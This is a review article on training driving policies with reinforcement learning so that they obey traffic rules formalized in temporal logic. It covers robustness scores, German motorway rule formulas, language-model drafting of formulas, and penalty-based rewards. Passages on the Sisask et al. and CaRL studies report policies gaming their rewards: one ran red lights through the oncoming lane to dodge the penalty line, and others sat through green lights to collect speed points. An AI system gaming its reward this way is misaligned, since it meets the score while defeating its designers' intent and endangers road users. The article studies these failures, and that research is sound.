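# Reinforcement learning of driving policies that comply with formalized traffic rules

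## Learned driving policies and the logic used to write rules for them

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and changes its behaviour to raise the score. Engineers use this method to train driving policies, which are learned functions that pick a vehicle's next action from what the vehicle observes. The method itself includes no knowledge of traffic law, so researchers rewrite traffic rules as formulas in temporal logic, a family of formal languages with operators for time such as "always" and "eventually". A computer can then check the policy's driving against the formulas, during training or on the road. Each formula captures one interpretation of a law, and a court may interpret that law differently.

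Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025) say in *No More Traffic Tickets* that many traffic rules are only implicit in the software of automated vehicles, scattered across fragments of code. They want the rules stated explicitly in one central place, with formal methods to ensure that the vehicle follows them. A learned policy makes the problem worse, because anything it has learned about right of way is encoded in the weights of a neural network, where no lawyer or engineer can read it.

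### Reinforcement learning in one motorway example

Suppose a car on a motorway comes up behind a slow lorry. Highway-env, the deliberately simple simulator in one experiment of *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026), represents such a scene by the position and speed of the ego vehicle (the one the policy controls) and of the four nearest vehicles ahead. These positions and speeds are the state. The policy picks one of five actions: steer left, steer right, speed up, slow down, or do nothing. The simulator then moves all the vehicles forward, which produces a new state, and returns a reward, here a number with one term for speed and one for collisions. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) gives the standard mathematical form, the Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the reward function, a transition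 function with the probability of each next state, and a discount factor γ.

The discount factor γ makes distant rewards count for less. Training tries to maximize the expected return, where the return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … and rₖ is the reward k steps ahead. Suppose the car earns 0.6 points per step behind the lorry and 1 point per step on open road, with γ = 0.9. Staying behind the lorry forever yields 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. If overtaking always succeeds and takes two steps, during which the car still earns 0.6 points per step, it yields 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.24. The value function gives, for each state, the expected return from following the policy from there on.

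If one overtaking attempt in ten ends in a crash that subtracts 20 points and stops the drive, the expected return of overtaking falls to 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.81 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20) = 6.81, which is still more than 6. A perfectly trained policy will therefore overtake, and crash in one attempt out of ten, unless the designer raises the penalty above 30. The same arithmetic applies to a penalty for breaking a traffic rule.

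The discount factor γ also determines how much future rewards and penalties count. In a simulator that advances by 0.1 seconds per step, a red light five seconds away is 50 steps ahead. The penalty for running it counts for about half a percent of its full value with γ = 0.9, and about 60 percent with γ = 0.99.

Many driving systems learn by the actor-critic method, which trains two neural networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value function. Training compares the return from an action with the critic's estimate. If an overtaking manoeuvre returns 9 where the critic estimated 6.8, training makes that action more likely in that state. Peiss, Wohlgemuth and colleagues (2023), in *Graph-Based Autonomous Driving with Traffic-Rule-Enhanced Curriculum Learning*, trained a motorway policy this way with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits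 how much the policy can change in one update. A policy can also be trained without a critic. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) samples a group of candidate actions in the same traffic scene, scores each, and shifts the policy towards those that score higher than the rest of the group.

### What trial and error leaves out

Early in training, a policy's actions are close to random. It would almost never stop at a line, wait for cross traffic and then depart, in that order, so it would rarely receive a reward for completing the whole sequence. Peiss and colleagues note that a learner facing many constraints from the start may take a long time to settle on a good policy, or may never do so. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) lists sparse rewards among the persistent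 problems in around 100 papers.

More exploration does not fix this, because the policy keeps only what raises its return. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tested which traffic rules a policy learns on its own. They trained on a map of Tartu in Estonia by self-play, meaning that the other vehicles in the simulation run the same policy. The reward added points for reaching waypoints and keeping to the lane, and subtracted points for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration and crossing the stop line at a red light. It contained nothing about yielding. The policy they examined for rule-following had 57 years' worth of driving experience.

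The policy had learned to turn from the correct lane, failing in only one of 128 scenarios. In another 63 scenarios, two vehicles approached a junction or roundabout on a collision course, one of them from a side road with a stop line. They never collided, but in 59 percent of cases the vehicle on the main road gave way to the one that should have waited. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its yielding changed in only one scenario. The policy had learned to avoid crashes by negotiation, which satisfied the reward without obeying the stop lines. At crosswalks, it stopped for 39 percent of waiting pedestrians.

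Even with an explicit penalty, a policy can learn to break the rule without being penalized. The red-light penalty applied only when the car crossed a line drawn across the lane entering the junction, and the policy sometimes avoided the line by driving through the red light in the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, found a less obvious case in an older and popular reward design, which gave points at every step for holding the ideal speed. The ideal speed at a red light is zero, so some policies learned to stay stopped through the green light and collect points during the next red.

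These findings come from small networks and may not hold for larger ones. Gigaflow, a self-play system with about ten times as many parameters, committed very few red-light violations on the same benchmarks. Sisask and colleagues believe it was trained with a similar penalty and cannot explain the difference. A larger network would not make it easier to reward yielding directly, however. A reward can include a rule only if the rule is defined precisely enough for a computer to check, and Sisask and colleagues report that they have no general algorithm for deciding whether a vehicle yielded at a stop line.

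### Operators for time

Temporal logic builds such definitions from predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the traffic scene, such as "is in the same lane". Evaluating every predicate at every time step of a drive produces a sequence of true and false values called a trace. Linear temporal logic (LTL) joins predicates with "not", "and", "or" and "if … then", and adds operators that apply across time steps in the trace. In the most common form of LTL, these operators cover only the present and future, but the logics used for traffic rules often include operators for the past as well.

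| Operator | Symbol | Traffic sentence |
|---|---|---|
| always | G | The vehicle always stays within the speed limit. |
| eventually | F | After passing a broken-down car, the vehicle eventually returns to its lane. |
| until | U | The vehicle stands behind the stop line until the light is green. |
| once in the past | O | The car ahead has cut in at some moment before now. |

The exact definitions have consequences that the English words don't suggest. *From Specifications to Behavior* (Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll, 2019) counts "p until q" as true only if q eventually becomes true. The sentence in the table is therefore false if a faulty light stays red forever, even if the driver keeps waiting behind the line. "If p then q" means "not p, or q", so it is true whenever p is false. A vehicle that never comes near another one therefore satisfies every rule about following distance.

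LTL can specify the order of events but not the time between them, so it can require a vehicle to return to its lane but not to do so within five seconds. Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches a time interval to each operator, so that F with the interval [0, 5] means "at some moment in the next five seconds". Traffic rules often need such time limits. For example, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, use "once" with an interval to give a driver a fixed time to restore the safe distance after another car has cut in. *TR2MTL* (2024) rules out LTL for traffic law for this reason and treats MTL and signal temporal logic (STL) as the suitable choices.

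STL keeps MTL's time intervals but replaces true-or-false predicates with inequalities over measured signals. For a speed limit of 30 metres per second, "within the limit" becomes 30 − v ≥ 0, where v is the measured speed. The value of 30 − v also shows how far the speed is below or above the limit. In practice the distinction between the two logics is loose, because researchers also attach numerical scores to MTL formulas and evaluate STL formulas at discrete time steps.

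### Robustness

The robustness of a formula measures how much a trajectory satisfies it (positive) or violates it (negative). With a limit of 30 m/s and speeds of 28, 31 and 29 at three successive steps, the margins are 2, −1 and 1. *Trajectory Planning with Signal Temporal Logic Costs using Deterministic Path Integral Optimization* (Halder, Homburger et al., 2025) sets out the usual scheme for combining these margins. "Always" takes the minimum over time, so "always within the limit" has robustness −1. "Eventually" takes the maximum, so "eventually within the limit" has robustness 2. "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "not" flips the sign. "Until" uses both minimum and maximum. For each moment at which the second condition might come true, it finds the smallest margin up to and including that moment, and then it takes the largest of these results.

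A computer can derive the score for any formula by applying these steps from the inside out, without a hand-made penalty for each rule. However, a minimum keeps only the worst moment, so a driver who does 31 m/s throughout scores −1, the same as the one who reached 31 once. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) reviews many replacements for the minimum that average the margins, accumulate them, or combine the size of a violation with its duration. The minimum can also compare quantities in different units. If "and" joins a rule with a speed margin of 2 m/s and a rule with a distance margin of 5 m, the score is 2, even though metres per second and metres are not comparable. Peiss and colleagues bound each rule's robustness between −1 and 1, which puts the rules on a common scale but does not settle whether half a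 unit of speeding is as bad as half a unit of tailgating.

### The case for learning

A motion planner, which need not be learned, chooses the vehicle's path and speed over the next few seconds. According to *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), planners traditionally represent a speed limit or a red light as a geometric obstacle in space and time and plan around it. This approach works for static rules but does not scale to rules about the behaviour of several road users.

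An alternative is to use a numerical optimizer to find the trajectory that maximizes the robustness score, but this is difficult because the score is neither smooth nor convex. In the example above, only the speed of 31 affects the score. Small changes to the other two speeds leave it unchanged, so the optimizer has no information about how to adjust them. Because the score is not convex, a blend of two good solutions can be a bad one. For example, a car can safely pass a stopped car on the left or on the right, but the average of those two paths runs into the back of the stopped car.

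Many optimizers handle this with mixed-integer encodings, which add yes-or-no variables to mark, for instance, which moment is the worst. Fifty such variables allow about 10¹⁵ combinations. Solvers rule out most of these without checking each one, but the worst-case computation grows exponentially with the number of variables, and long time intervals and nested operators add more variables. Other optimizers replace the minimum with a smooth approximation, so they solve a slightly different problem from the one the rule defines.

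Wang, Pillmayer and Althoff argue for learning in *Learning to Obey Traffic Rules using Constrained Policy Optimization* (2022) because existing planners scale badly with the complexity of traffic rules or leave the rules out. Reinforcement learning moves the heavy computation into training, so the trained policy computes actions quickly. An algorithm such as PPO needs only the value of the reward, not its gradient. However, learned methods typically come without formal guarantees, as Halder and colleagues note in the 2026 paper.

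The case for learned policies is weaker than it was in 2022. Both papers by Halder's group present planners that sample many candidate trajectories, score each and home in on the best, so they need neither gradients nor training. Hand-written planners also remain strong in simulation. On a CARLA benchmark whose score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions, Jaeger and colleagues' learned policy scored 64 and the rule-based planner PDM-Lite scored 73. PDM-Lite had an unfair advantage because it receives the type and parameters of each test scenario, which no real vehicle would have.

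### Monitors, recorded traffic and simulators

A monitor is a program that checks a trajectory against formalized rules. It has to relate vehicle data, which consist of positions, speeds and accelerations, to rules that use vague terms such as "safe distance", a problem that Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) describe in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*. The monitor of Maierhofer and colleagues first computes the predicates from the raw data, for example by testing whether two vehicles occupy a common lane, and then evaluates the temporal formula on the resulting truth values. Its input can come from any planner or from human drivers, and they ran it on recorded data from more than 2,500 vehicles. Esterle and colleagues check planned manoeuvres, so that the vehicle can discard unlawful ones before driving them.

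Some rules require a separate check for every other vehicle within sensor range, so the amount of computation grows with the number of vehicles. Peiss and colleagues, who recompute robustness at each training step, restrict the calculation to the most relevant neighbours of the ego vehicle. Trajectories are also finite. If one ends halfway through an overtaking manoeuvre, "eventually returns to its lane" evaluates to false, although the vehicle may have returned a second later.

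The experiments repeatedly use three resources. CommonRoad is a collection of motion-planning scenarios, each with a road map, other road users and a goal for the ego vehicle. The highD dataset contains the paths of vehicles on German motorways, taken from drone recordings. CARLA is an open-source driving simulator with detailed towns, traffic lights and pedestrians. Recorded traffic is realistic but fixed, so in a plain replay the other vehicles do not brake when the ego vehicle cuts in front of them. In a simulator they can react, but only in the ways their programmers specified.

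Each test bed also has its own version of the rules. Sisask and colleagues penalized a vehicle for touching the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation when the light turns red after the vehicle has crossed the line but before it has fully entered the junction. Sisask and colleagues estimate that this mismatch explains 84 percent of the red-light violations they inspected.

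### Where a rule can act on a policy

Traffic rules are most commonly built into the reward. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* uses a rule-based reward to fine-tune a network that maps images and language to driving controls, after a first round of training on demonstrations. For each candidate action, a program determines which rules apply in the scene, averages their scores and adds a small bonus for the fraction satisfied. A separate penalty discourages departures from what an expert driver did. Peiss and colleagues include the robustness of three motorway rules in both the reward and the state, so that the policy can observe how close it is to a violation before it is penalized. This stabilized training and improved goal-reaching. Wang and colleagues write the rules as constraints on the training problem, separate from the reward.

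A rule can also be enforced by restricting the policy's actions. If the car in the motorway example is already at the limit, a program can remove, or mask, "go faster" from its five options before the policy chooses. Peiss and colleagues point out that either a penalty or masking can teach a simple rule such as a speed limit, but that the penalty is not provably safe. Masking is much harder to compute for a rule about other people's behaviour, because whether an action is lawful now may depend on what the car in the next lane does three seconds later.

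The remaining entry point is the order among goals. Halder and colleagues' 2026 paper opens with a broken-down car blocking the lane, so the ego vehicle cannot both stay within its lane boundaries and make progress. A weighted sum of the two goals can resolve the conflict, but someone has to tune the weights, often again for each kind of scene. A strict ranking compares trajectories on the most important rule first and uses the next rule only to break a tie, so no amount of progress can outweigh a collision. *Informed Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds a rulebook, which is a set of rules with a priority order, into the reward. Its policies learn to make controlled exceptions to a traffic rule when the situation requires it.

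## Writing a traffic law as a temporal-logic formula

Someone has to write a traffic rule as a formula before it can be used in a reward, an action mask or a ranking. The formula replaces a sentence of statute, which a judge can interpret case by case, with a test that always gives the same answer for the same trajectory. Maierhofer and colleagues wrote such formulas for German motorways in 2020, and later projects still reuse them.

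They attribute the vagueness of traffic law to the courts' need to decide cases on little evidence. An automated vehicle records the scene around it, so it can be held to much more exact rules. This is a good argument for precision, but it doesn't determine which precise rule to adopt. The engineers chose many of the numbers in the motorway rule set themselves.

### Four steps from statute to formula

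The first step is to gather every legal source that bears on a rule. Maierhofer and colleagues used the German Road Traffic Regulation (StVO), the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (a treaty on which many countries base their traffic laws), court decisions and a legal commentary, and consulted lawyers. The statute alone is often not enough. For example, their rule against driving faster than the traffic in the lane to the left combines three StVO provisions with several notes from the commentary, because the exceptions depend on whether that lane holds a queue, slow-moving traffic or a jam.

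The next step is to restate the law in ordinary language, one situation at a time. Section 4(1) of the StVO requires drivers to keep a sufficient distance from the vehicle ahead and not to brake hard without a compelling reason. Maierhofer and colleagues split these duties into two rules, R_G1 and R_G2. A lawyer can compare such a restatement with the statute, but few lawyers could do the same with a formula. The restatement is therefore a good first document to request when auditing such a system.

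The third step defines the predicates, which should be modular so that all rules that use "is in the same lane" share one definition of it. The last step joins the predicates into a formula that matches the restatement. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, from the same year, similarly combines legal study with formalization, using LTL for rules on dual carriageways.

### The safe-distance rule

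Under section 4(1), a driver must normally leave enough room to stop behind the vehicle in front, even if it brakes suddenly. In the restatement, the ego vehicle must keep a safe distance from all vehicles ahead in its lane, so that it hits none of them if one or several stop suddenly. If another car cuts in and makes the gap too small, the restatement's second sentence gives the ego vehicle a fixed time from the start of the cut-in to restore it. Maierhofer and colleagues set this time to three seconds. BGN's *Abstand*, a leaflet on following distance from a German workplace-accident insurer, gives drivers the same figure for motorways.

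The rule needs four predicates. Two vehicles are in the same lane if they occupy at least one lane in common, so a car straddling a lane marking is in both lanes. Another vehicle is ahead if its rear bumper is further along the road than the ego vehicle's front bumper. It is cutting in if it occupies more than one lane, one of them the ego vehicle's, and is heading towards the ego vehicle's side. The fourth predicate, "safe distance", compares the gap with a calculated minimum. With shortened names, R_G1 reads:

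G( same lane ∧ ahead ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s]( cutting in ∧ P(¬cutting in) ) ⟹ safe distance )

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", ⟹ means "if … then", and P means "at the previous time step". The innermost part, "cutting in now and not cutting in one step ago", is true only when a cut-in begins. The operator O, "once in the past", makes the expression true for the next three seconds as well, and the ¬ in front negates it, giving "no cut-in has begun in the last three seconds". The formula therefore requires the ego vehicle to keep a safe distance at every moment from any vehicle ahead in the same lane that has not just cut in.

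The formula leaves out part of the law. The statute's "normally" has no counterpart in the formula, which begins with "always". The formula also requires nothing during the three-second grace period, so the ego vehicle could even accelerate towards the car that cut in, as long as the gap is large enough when the period ends. The grace period can also restart by accident, because the cut-in predicate depends on the other car's heading. If the measured heading of a car on the lane marking flickers between "towards" and "away", each flicker counts as a new cut-in and starts another three seconds.

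### Why eleven metres satisfies the formula

The calculation of the safe distance assumes that the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. The ego vehicle carries on at its speed v for a reaction time t and then brakes with deceleration a. It comes to rest after v·t + v²/(2a) metres. The vehicle ahead, with speed w and deceleration b, needs w²/(2b) metres. The gap has to cover the difference:

d = v·t + v²/(2a) − w²/(2b)

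Comparing the two stopping points is enough only because Maierhofer and colleagues assume that the vehicle ahead can brake harder than the ego vehicle. Otherwise the vehicles could collide while both were still moving, even if their stopping points were far enough apart.

The paper uses decelerations of 10 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 10.5 m/s² for the vehicle ahead, and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. If both cars drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the safe distance is 9 + 45 − 42.9 = 11.1 metres, which the ego vehicle covers in less than 0.4 seconds. The guideline German drivers learn is half the speedometer reading in metres, which is 54 metres at this speed. Official fines also depend on half the speedometer reading, and Hessisches Wirtschaftsministerium's *Bußgeldkatalog* (2025), a catalogue of traffic fines from the state of Hesse, lists them in tenths of that value. At 108 km/h they work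 out as follows.

| Gap at 108 km/h | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 54 m or more | meets the half-the-speedometer guideline |
| below 27 m | 75 euros, 1 penalty point |
| below 21.6 m | 100 euros, 1 point |
| below 16.2 m | 160 euros, 2 points, one-month driving ban |
| below 10.8 m | 240 euros, 2 points, two-month ban |
| below 5.4 m | 320 euros, 2 points, three-month ban |

A car that follows at 11.2 metres satisfies R_G1 at every moment, and its driver could lose the licence for a month.

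Cut-ins make the difference even larger. Suppose a car enters the lane six metres ahead, also at 30 m/s. If the ego vehicle slows by only 0.4 m/s² for three seconds, roughly what a driver gets by easing off the accelerator, its speed falls to 28.8 m/s and the gap grows to 7.8 metres. The required distance drops to 7.3 metres because the ego vehicle is now slower than the car ahead. The formula is therefore satisfied, even though a 7.8-metre gap falls in the 240-euro band.

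Most of the safe distance comes from the reaction time. With a reaction time of one second, the safe distance at 30 m/s would be 32 metres, which is above the threshold for fines but far below the guideline. Weaker braking has little effect. BGN's rule of thumb is that braking distances double in the rain, which corresponds to halving both decelerations. This raises the safe distance only from 11.1 to 13.3 metres, because in the formula the car ahead also brakes half as hard.

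Maierhofer and colleagues chose these parameters for checking recorded traffic, and even so, more than a third of the recorded drivers violated the rule. The paper calls the values user-defined and does not propose them as limits for a vehicle on the road. Other systems have since used the rule. *SanDRA* (2025), for example, uses R_G1 to verify driving decisions made by a large language model. A policy trained on R_G1 with the published values would have no incentive to keep a gap of more than 11 metres, so anyone who reuses the formula has to choose the values again. A developer who wants to avoid fines at speeds above 80 km/h could add a second condition that the gap must be at least 0.9 seconds times the speed, which in metres is a quarter of the speedometer reading in km/h.

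### How a formula can go wrong

The formula for R_G1 matches its restatement, but its numbers are a problem. Other formulas can fail to match their restatements. The companion rule R_G2 forbids unnecessary braking. Maierhofer and colleagues explain in words that braking is unnecessary if the road ahead is free and the ego vehicle brakes harder than 2 m/s², or if it still has a safe distance and brakes much harder than the car in front.

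In the 2020 paper, however, the predicate is printed as an implication: if the acceleration is negative, then one of these two cases applies. The implication is true for a car cruising at constant speed, because its acceleration is not negative. The car therefore counts as braking unnecessarily, which R_G2 forbids. Under this definition, only a car that never stops braking could obey the rule. The paper's software must have computed something else, since about 95 percent of the recorded vehicles passed. Replacing "if … then" with "and" fixes the definition.

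A second easy mistake in the same line is to leave out a bracket. The first case begins with "there is no vehicle such that", followed by three conditions: it is ahead, it is in the same lane, and the ego vehicle brakes hard. The "no" should apply only to the first two conditions. Without a bracket after them, it also applies to the third, so gentle braking counts as unnecessary too.

Missing time limits cause another kind of error. Rule R_I5 forbids moving into the right-hand lane when a vehicle in front is about to join from an access ramp. The formula uses "eventually" for both "about to join" and the lane change, but gives neither a time interval, and in this paper an operator without an interval extends to the end of the recording. If a driver in the left lane passes a ramp while another car is joining and moves to the right ten minutes later, the formula counts this as a violation.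 The data could not have exposed this error, because each recording lasted several seconds and the recorded roads had no ramps, which is why the researchers left R_I5 out of the main evaluation.

Recorded traffic is generally a weak test of formulas. Three of the motorway rules (on stopping, on reversing and turning, and on the emergency lane) had 100 percent compliance because the situations they cover never occurred in the recordings. Small invented scenes where the correct result is known would test the formulas better. For example, a scene with a single car cruising on an empty road would have immediately revealed the mistake in R_G2.

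### Checking formulas by proof

Proof assistants offer a stricter check. These programs accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. In 2017, Rizaldi and colleagues used one, Isabelle/HOL, to formalize German rules on overtaking. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* that such work shows a computer can verify safety properties of traffic rules, but experts still had to write the formalization by hand.

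A proof can establish that a monitor computes exactly what the definitions require, but not that the definitions match the statute. Trying to prove statements that should be obvious can still help find mistakes in the definitions. For example, the statement "a car that is not braking is not braking unnecessarily" cannot be proved under the printed definition in R_G2, and the failed attempt would show which connective is wrong.

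Rules can also conflict even when each one is sound on its own. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes modelling each rule as a timed automaton, a diagram of states with clocks that limit when the system may move from one state to the next. Running several of these automata in parallel would show which rules conflict.

### Intersections

The 2020 rules cover motorways, which are easier to formalize, and assume a road without intersections where all adjacent lanes run in the same direction. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff extended the approach to intersections in 2022.

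The definition of crossing a stop line needs two time steps, with the line ahead of the vehicle at the first and no longer ahead at the next. Priority is harder to define. Section 8 of the StVO, as reprinted by the Hessisches Wirtschaftsministerium, gives priority to traffic from the right, unless signs regulate it differently or the other vehicle comes from a field or forest track. Drivers who have to wait must show in good time that they will do so, in particular by approaching at moderate speed, and may proceed only if this will neither endanger nor substantially hinder the vehicle with priority. The formula must account for the signs on each approach, the type of road each vehicle comes from, where each vehicle intends to go, and a threshold for "substantially".

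The resulting formula is long and has many cases. A planner has to deal with all of them several times a second, although most are irrelevant at any given junction.

### Simplifying a formula for the scene at hand

Lercher, Reisenberg and Althoff (2025), in *Efficiently Ensuring Traffic Rule Compliance of Motion Plans by Incorporating Scenario Knowledge*, remove the irrelevant parts of the traffic rules before planning starts. For instance, if no vehicle is approaching from the right, the ego vehicle will satisfy the right-before-left rule whatever it does, so the planner can ignore the rule.

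To find such cases, the method must determine which predicates are already settled before the ego vehicle chooses its path. It does this by computing all the positions and speeds the ego vehicle could reach at each time step. For example, a car travelling at 30 m/s that can brake at 10 m/s² and accelerate at 5 m/s² will be between 25 and 32.5 metres further on after one second. If another vehicle's rear bumper will then be 40 metres beyond the current position of the ego vehicle's front bumper, "ahead" is certainly true at that moment. Other predicates are certainly false, and the rest depend on the path the ego vehicle chooses.

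Lercher and colleagues demonstrate the simplification on R_G1 without the cut-in clause, for two other vehicles. The full formula contains three statements about each vehicle, six in total: it is in the same lane, it is ahead, and the distance to it is safe. If the ego vehicle cannot reach the first vehicle's lane within the planning horizon, "same lane" is false throughout. The "if … then" for that vehicle is then automatically true, so its three statements can be removed. If the second vehicle is certain to be ahead in the ego vehicle's lane, two more statements can be removed, and the planner only has to keep a safe distance from that vehicle.

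The method guarantees that any trajectory the ego vehicle could drive in the scene satisfies the short formula exactly when it satisfies the original. In recorded motorway and intersection scenes, the method made planning 5.8 to 68 times faster, depending on the planner. But the guarantee depends on the scene's prediction of what other road users will do. If the prediction contains only the most likely path for each vehicle and one of them does something else, the guarantee no longer covers what happens on the road. Set-based prediction avoids this by computing every position that another road user could reach, but it determines the truth of fewer predicates in advance, so the formulas are longer.

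Lercher et al. and *SanDRA* both convert the motorway rules from MTL to forms of LTL. LTL has no time limits, but their scenes advance in steps of fixed length, so a time limit can be written as a number of steps. With steps of 0.1 seconds, "within the last three seconds" becomes "at one of the last 30 steps".

### Drafts by language models

Writing formulas by hand requires people who know both law and logic, and the work must be repeated for each country and each amendment. Since 2024, several groups have tested whether large language models can write the first draft.

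*TR2MTL* used 50 rules from the StVO and the Vienna Convention, each with a human-written formula. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 received two worked examples and then translated new rules. It got 73 percent right when the examples included step-by-step reasoning and 44 percent when they gave only the finished formulas. All its formulas were grammatical, so a syntax check would have caught none of the errors. Most of the errors were wrong connectives, and the next most common were wrong predicates.

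The task was also easier than translating a statute because the researchers had already merged cross-referenced provisions and replaced vague phrases. Section 3(1) of the StVO requires drivers to go only as fast as they can while keeping constant control of the vehicle, and to adapt to the road, traffic, visibility and weather. In the test set, this became a requirement to stay below the maximum speed limit, which a car driving at 100 km/h on ice could satisfy.

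Some of the reference formulas are also wrong. The rule defining when a vehicle passes a stop line should say that if the condition described above holds, the vehicle has passed the line. The printed formula reverses the implication, so the line can go from ahead of the vehicle to behind it without counting as passed. Another rule requires the ego vehicle to give way to pedestrians and cyclists at junctions unless there is a traffic sign 205. Sign 205 is the German give-way sign, so the formula removes the duty to yield when the ego vehicle is at a give-way sign, yet a model that reproduced it would have scored a point.

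More recent studies use newer models and harder texts. Zin and colleagues took 20 rules about the solid white line from German court decisions, kept the original legal wording, and had GPT-4.1 translate them into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. With a prompt that divided the task into four stages, including a description of the traffic scene that the rule presupposes, the researchers judged 15 of the 20 translations correct. Two simpler methods, which each used 19 worked examples, got 11 and 12 right. With so few rules, a lead of three or four is weak evidence that the staged prompt is better. All the methods failed on three rules. One of these forbids drivers to begin overtaking where the lane is so narrow that they would have to cross the line, and no translation connected the narrowness with the ban.

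Prolog has no built-in operators for time, so rules such as "stop until the light turns green" tended to turn into bans without any "until". The model also left vague terms unchanged. It would write a predicate called "safe distance" without giving a number, which is faithful to the text but can't be used by a monitor.

Both of these studies needed people to judge the answers. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tried to check translations without reference answers. A language model translates a rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. A solver then searches for a situation in which the two formulas give different results. If there is none, the translations have probably preserved the rule's meaning. They applied this check to 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code,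 using first-order logic, which has no operators for time.

On the first attempt, the two formulas matched for 45 percent of the rules with Claude Opus 4.6 and for 61 percent with GPT-5.2. When they did not match, a model identified which of the three translations was wrong and had it redone, up to three times. The match rate was highest, at 91 percent, when GPT-5.2 translated and Claude diagnosed the errors. This figure measures agreement between two formulas, so it is not comparable with the 73 or 75 percent above. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version and the second formula will also lack it, so the formulas can still match. A separate program compared the original rules with the English versions and found that, for 12.5 percent of the rules whose formulas matched, the two texts were unrelated or contradictory, although that program is unreliable on legal text.

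The same mistakes turn up in all three studies. English uses "and" where logic needs "or". A rule that applies "at roundabouts and crossroads" applies at either, but only the GPT models in *TR2MTL* handled this correctly. In one of Zin and colleagues' simpler methods, GPT-4.1 treated a lane for traffic going straight on or turning left as a lane for doing both. Mistakes with exceptions are more dangerous. Amrollahi and colleagues found that a clause suspending a duty could become a positive statement in the round trip, and the model then encoded it with the opposite meaning. They advise against using such formulas in safety-critical systems unless an expert in formal methods has reviewed them.

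Some newer systems replace part of that review with software. In *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026), one language model writes a program for the traffic regulations and a second judges whether it is faithful to the text. They repeat this until the judge and the compiler both accept the program. Because the judge is also a language model, it may misread an exception in the same way as the writer. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang et al., 2026) instead uses a type checker, which applies fixed rules and returns errors to the model for repair. Each clause must name the vehicle whose motion it may change and the vehicles it may refer to. The formulas describe test scenarios, not laws, and the method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of 16 types of pre-crash situation. Applied to laws, a type checker would not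 detect a formula that gave sign 205 a meaning other than "give way".

All of these systems start from a rule that someone has already picked out, but finding the provisions that apply to a given scene is a task in itself. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how well a small language model, Qwen3-8B, does this. They split Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and had the model assign each one to the situations it covers, out of 227 categories. Without further training, the model found 96 percent of the correct categories, but four out of five that it named were wrong. For example, if a provision merely mentioned traffic lights, the model assigned it to intersections and crosswalks. After conventional fine-tuning, 87 percent of the categories it named were correct, but it found only 39 percent of those that applied. Jian and colleagues then trained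 a small set of parameters for each category. With this method, the model found 95 percent of the correct categories, and 76 percent of those it named were correct. Reviewers have to spend some time on superfluous provisions, but a missed provision is never turned into a formula, so no monitor will report its violation.

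## Training with rule compliance in the reward

A policy learns only from numerical rewards, so formalized rules must be part of the reward to affect training. Researchers have tried four main ways to add them.

| Design | Reward at each step |
|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | task reward − c × (number of rules broken at this step) |
| Graded reward | task reward + w × ρ, where ρ is the robustness |
| Reward machine | δ(u, u′), where u and u′ are the machine's states before and after the step |
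| Learned penalty weight | task reward − λ × cost, where the training process adjusts λ |

The task reward covers everything other than rule compliance, such as speed and progress, and the designer chooses c and w. All four designs reduce the reward the policy can gain by violating rules, but none makes violations impossible.

### Fixed penalties

In the simplest version, Li, Patel and Büskens (*Let Hybrid A\* Path Planner Obey Traffic Rules*, 2024) subtract one point from the reward at every time step for each rule the car is breaking. Their two rules, written in LTL, require the car to stay in the rightmost lane unless the traffic around it is dense, and to have a safe distance to the vehicle in front while it changes lanes. The policy only decides whether to stay in the lane or move left or right. A conventional search algorithm, hybrid A\*, then plans a collision-free path. Each decision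 stays in force for 300 simulation steps so that the manoeuvre can finish.

In tests on a new map, these policies obeyed the keep-right rule in more than 85 percent of time steps. When the policy could issue a new command at every step, compliance fell as low as 78 percent, because the planner rejected commands that arrived during a manoeuvre. Li and colleagues also ran the system on two model cars. The simulated vehicles drove at 1 and 2 km/h, so the results are weak evidence about real traffic, and the researchers concede that hand-written decision rules might do better in their test.

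The reward consists only of the two penalties, so a car that follows a slow vehicle forever receives the maximum reward of zero. The lane-change rule also ignores the vehicle behind, so cutting in front of another vehicle is not penalized.

Even when the rules are complete, a fixed penalty also fails to reflect how serious a breach is. At 30 m/s, the safe distance given in the previous section is 11.1 metres, so gaps of 11 metres and 2 metres receive the same penalty. A policy that has learned to drive at 2 metres therefore does not reduce its penalty by widening the gap to 9. Applying the penalty once per breach, instead of at every step, also gives the policy no reason to end a breach that has already begun.

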